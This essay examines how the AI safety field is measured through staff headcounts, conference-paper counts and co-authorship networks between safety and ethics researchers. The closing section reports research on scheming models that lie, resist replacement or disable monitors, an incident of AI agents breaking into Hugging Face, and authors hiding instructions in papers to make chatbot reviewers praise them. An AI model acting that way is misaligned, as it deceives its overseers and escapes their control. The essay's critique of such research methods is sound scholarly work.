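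The statement attracted such varied signatories partly because it proposed no specific action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed that letter, but Hinton and the three company heads did not. Signatories also interpreted the one-sentence statement differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then wrote on his blog that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs among the risks that deserve serious attention.

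The statement is good evidence that worry about AI had reached the most senior people in the field. But signing it took little time, and most signatories then continued their existing work.

### Counting staff

One public headcount, last updated in September 2025, estimates the number of full-time-equivalent workers in AI safety. The table's last column gives the annual growth rate that would produce the change.

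| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The headcount's compiler also fitted a curve to the technical numbers and got a growth rate of only 21 per cent a year, partly because the curve starts in 2010 and includes a slow decade. The policy numbers fit a straight line better, so they have no fitted growth rate.

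The other reason is how the compiler seems to have estimated staff numbers for past years. The table behind the curve has a single staff number for each organisation. If that number applies to every year since the organisation began, Google DeepMind already had 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up. Adding up the staff of groups founded by 2022 in this way gives about 400 technical workers for that year, instead of the 300 in the earlier estimate. This makes the field's growth since 2022 look slower than it was.

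The list leaves out many people. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley objected that many academics work on safety without calling it that, and that Chinese institutes were largely missing. He counted about 18 technical staff at his own centre, compared with 10 on the list. The policy list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

Other errors make the total too high. Apart Research, which runs research competitions, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

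The policy total is harder to interpret than the technical one. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, who enforce a statute, and 15 each at the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which most observers would place closer to the ethics camp. Some of the fivefold rise since 2022 may therefore come from a more inclusive list. The compiler accepted that the headcount measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which is smaller than the number who work on AI safety.

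New organisations are still appearing quickly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a hand-compiled history of the field, calls 2024 a record year for founding them. The headcount narrowly supports this, with 15 technical groups dating from 2024 and 14 from 2022. The history also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the budgets, since Coefficient Giving spent $168m on technical safety and related work in 2024, while the British institute, the largest of the national bodies, had about £66m a year. The claim may be true of money announced in 2023, because governments often announce several years' funding at once.

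### Counting conference papers

A 2026 count covers papers instead of staff. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and classed 2,328 as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
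| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The compilers then searched the full texts for links to the established safety camp. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56 per cent) had one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve did (16 per cent). A single paper changes the 2019 share by 11 percentage points, so that year is a poor baseline for the trend. The share for all years together is a better one, at about 600 of 2,300 papers, or 26 per cent. The camp publishes more each year, but output from outside it has grown faster.

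A paper counts as linked if its first page or acknowledgements name an organisation, training programme or funder on the compilers' list. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the organisations that authors belonged to, which would hardly change the 2026 figure. The list is generous in including the leading AI companies and Mila, the large Montreal institute that Bengio founded, where many people work on other subjects. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common funder in 10.

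The definition is strict in one respect, since an author could have taken a BlueDot course and read the Alignment Forum every day and still count as having no link. The 804 unlinked papers in 2026 show that most authors did not depend on the camp's employers or money, but they may still have learned about the problem from its members.

Some of the growth may also come from labeling similar work as safety. The classifier put fairness, truthfulness and most work on explaining models in other categories, but it counted 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Together these make up a quarter of the total. A security researcher who used to attack image classifiers can now attack chatbots with similar methods, and will probably mention safety in the abstract. Readers can't tell from the abstract alone whether the researcher's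 concerns have changed.

Even similar counts differ on what the field contains. The count used here includes 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities among 2,328 safety papers, while Silva and Oduro found 11 among 2,182.

The field looks far larger under a broader definition and wider coverage. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, compared with 215 in the conference count for 2019 to 2023. Most of this gap arises because ETO covers far more than three conferences. As a share of the papers examined, the results are much closer, at about 2 per cent for ETO and 0.9 per cent for the conference count.

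### Ahmed's epistemic community

These totals don't measure whether the people behind them think alike. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues addressed that question in 2024 by describing AI safety as an "epistemic community". They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one. They examined four "sites", or areas of activity, for the habits that keep this community together.

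The first site is recruitment through web forums and careers advice, where newcomers learn the community's vocabulary and find its jobs. The second is forecasting. An estimate that human-level AI will arrive within ten years turns a philosophical worry into something funders can plan for. The third is research papers, which turn moral concern into technical problems that engineers can work on. The last is prize competitions, which pay outsiders to think about the community's questions. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5m for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

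Each site supports the others. A student may change careers because of a forecast posted on a forum, later enter a competition, and publish the result on the same forum.

This sort of study is good at explaining how an idea spreads from a blog to a company or a ministry, but it cannot show how many safety researchers hold the idea. Ahmed and colleagues studied places where the community gathers, so a researcher who publishes at ICML and never visits a forum would hardly appear. They also deliberately left out the ethics camp, which has its own conferences, mentors and funders. Without a comparison, readers cannot tell whether the safety community is unusually close-knit for an academic field.

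The description probably fits the field of 2022 better than that of 2026. In 2022 the Future Fund was spending heavily, and the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers between them. Ahmed and her co-authors worked together at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, which describes a second project on the working practices of alignment specialists. Observing people at work could help show how much the community's ideas shape what they do each day.

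### Who writes with whom

The best-known measurement of the gap between the safety and ethics camps is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant.

The keywords also determine each paper's camp. A paper that matches only safety words is "pure" safety, one that matches only ethics words is pure ethics, and any other is mixed. Some words are on surprising lists. "Explainability" is a safety word, so a paper on explaining refused loans is more likely to count as safety, while a proposal to license dangerous models is more likely to count as ethics because "AI governance" is an ethics word. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and plain "transparency"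 is on the ethics list, so any paper that uses the longer phrase matches both lists and counts as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also asked the language model to name each paper's camp, and repeating the analysis with its answers would be an easy check.

They then labelled the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection as pure safety (27 per cent), pure ethics (22 per cent) or mixed (51 per cent). More than half had therefore used the vocabulary of both camps, which is weak support for a finding of deep division.

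Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp. Among collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. If there were 100 collaborations between the camps, these two percentages would imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, without counting a separate group of mixed authors. So Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or put each of them on one side.

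The mixed authors must be in the network under a safety or ethics label. Every paper by a pure author contains only the words of that author's camp, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. If the network contained only pure authors, all collaborations would stay within a camp, and the figure would be 100 per cent.

This is circular, because an author's label depends partly on the same collaborations that the label is then used to classify. For example, a researcher might write one paper on biased hiring and then two on red-teaming with a safety specialist. If the larger share of her papers decides her label, she counts as a safety researcher, and her work with the specialist counts as collaboration within the safety camp, even though it is the kind of cross-camp collaboration the study was meant to find.

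Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or redrawn the connections at random. Both tests remove the built-in agreement between co-authors along with any real preference, so neither can separate the two. A fairer method would label each author in a pair using only the papers she wrote without the other.

The divide is probably real, but smaller than the headline figure of 83 per cent suggests. With two camps of roughly equal size, about half of all partnerships would fall within a camp by chance. Some of the gap between 50 and 83 per cent must come from the method, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much.

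The camps are less separate in the network of papers than in the network of authors. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and 71.2 per cent of these links stay within a camp. Of the links that involve a safety paper, 46.5 per cent lead to another safety paper, compared with about a third expected by chance. There is still some separation, but many people evidently write papers of both kinds.

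### The few who connect the camps

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on a small number of people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0 per cent of these chains.

The split between the camps accounts for only about five percentage points of that concentration. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, making "safety" and "ethics" two random groups, the same 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains. Most co-author networks have a few people with a great many collaborators, who will connect almost any two groups.

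The claim that these connections are fragile has a similar weakness. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share carried by the top 1 per cent to zero, but this is almost inevitable because those 100 include all 46 people in the top 1 per cent. Shuffling the labels gives the same result.

A less prominent result is better evidence about unity. Two safety researchers are linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps in 23.6 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for two ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Random labels would have linked 21.5 per cent of the pairs that cross the divide, so the camps are somewhat separate. But ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own, so the ethics camp hardly looks like a single group. The safety camp is more tightly connected, which gives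 some support to people who describe it as a network.

### Two literatures that grow more alike

In a 2026 study of 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the AI safety and AI ethics camps write about. The papers are split almost equally between the two. The ethics half is every paper published since 2018 at two conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety has no comparable conference, so they started with the 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added 1,397 from the websites of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND.

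Both camps worry about models that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone responsible after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics papers often involve the people whom a system affects, for instance in workshops about its design, and safety papers almost never do. The ethics papers contain no work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

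Safety and ethics papers have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by converting each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how closely the vectors from the two camps pointed in the same direction.

They warn that AI writing tools may be partly responsible, since these tools make everyone's prose sound alike. Another possible cause is that both camps now study language models. Ten years ago a safety paper might have been about a simulated robot and an ethics paper about a court's risk scores, while today both may be about the same chatbot. Comparing each camp with machine learning papers on unrelated subjects would show whether the two are really converging or all AI research is becoming more uniform.

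This result is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's, because two groups can study the same problem without working together. But the studies conflict over which camp a given paper belongs to.

| Paper | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 2026 conference count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method for explaining refused loans, at FAccT | Leans safety ("explainability") | Ethics | Absent |
| The "windfall clause" proposal from Oxford's governance group, at AIES | Leans ethics if it mentions "AI governance" | Ethics | Absent |
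| A university security group's attack on a chatbot, at ICML | Safety ("jailbreaking") | Absent, unless the authors are on the list | Safety, with no link to the camp |
| A research paper on METR's website | Absent | Safety | Absent |

The windfall clause came from researchers central to the longtermist lineage, but two of these methods would probably count it as ethics research because of one phrase or the conference where it appeared.

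Some findings follow almost directly from such choices. Nearly four-fifths of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers come from people or organisations chosen in advance, so their results describe what established safety groups publish. They cannot show that safety research in general ignores the people AI affects, because a security department that does involve those people would not be on the list. The conference count has the opposite bias. It includes many outsiders partly because insiders publish much of their work outside conferences.

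Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception counts any work that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety. Most of the papers on both sides would then belong to the same field, which would make all these comparisons meaningless.

### Insularity and peer review

Critics of the camp's insularity focus mainly on work that does not appear at conferences. In Transformer, David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics thought alignment research "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Some specialists in language processing now complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the existing literature and rediscover its methods.

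Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside a safety institution, Britain's AI Security Institute. In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues there compared research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who hoped that apes could talk collected many ambiguous stories. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she might also have been naming the water and the bird separately. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, found that he was often copying his teachers.

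Summerfield and colleagues saw the same danger in stories about models that lie or resist replacement. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that superhuman AI might be near and might therefore read too much into ambiguous results. The remedy is ordinary experimental practice, such as stating a hypothesis beforehand and including control conditions. For example, a test of whether a model will disable its monitor to reach a goal needs a control in which doing so would not help. If the model disables the monitor just as often in the control, it was probably not scheming.

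Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Their paper came out a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A real break-in is much stronger evidence of dangerous behaviour than a staged test, but finding out why the agents did it still requires the care that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

The usual defence of working outside the journals is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to sit and write. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, argued more practically that he can message someone he knows but has to investigate a stranger who applies.

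Peer review in computer science is also a weak standard. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. ICML has condemned this practice and has also forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot praise the work. Safety researchers, like most machine learning researchers, post their papers online before peer review. A good discussion on the Alignment Forum may be more careful than three hurried reviews.

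Speed is a good reason to publish before review but doesn't justify skipping it, because a group can post a paper and submit it to a conference a month later, as other machine learning researchers routinely do. Altair's argument actually describes the problem, since researchers who hire and consult people they already know will rarely hear from anyone who disagrees with their assumptions. Forum readers can be excellent critics of an experiment and still share those assumptions.

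Judging by the 2026 count, outside review appears to be most lacking in research on scheming and related subjects. The three conferences have 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on methods for training aligned models, so outside reviewers regularly check work in both areas. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is scheming, and five on deliberately building misaligned models to study them. These subjects are newer, and the conferences may have rejected papers from some groups. But few claims that an AI has deceived its makers have been through conference review, even though they are among the most alarming in the field and the most useful to a government deciding whether to act.
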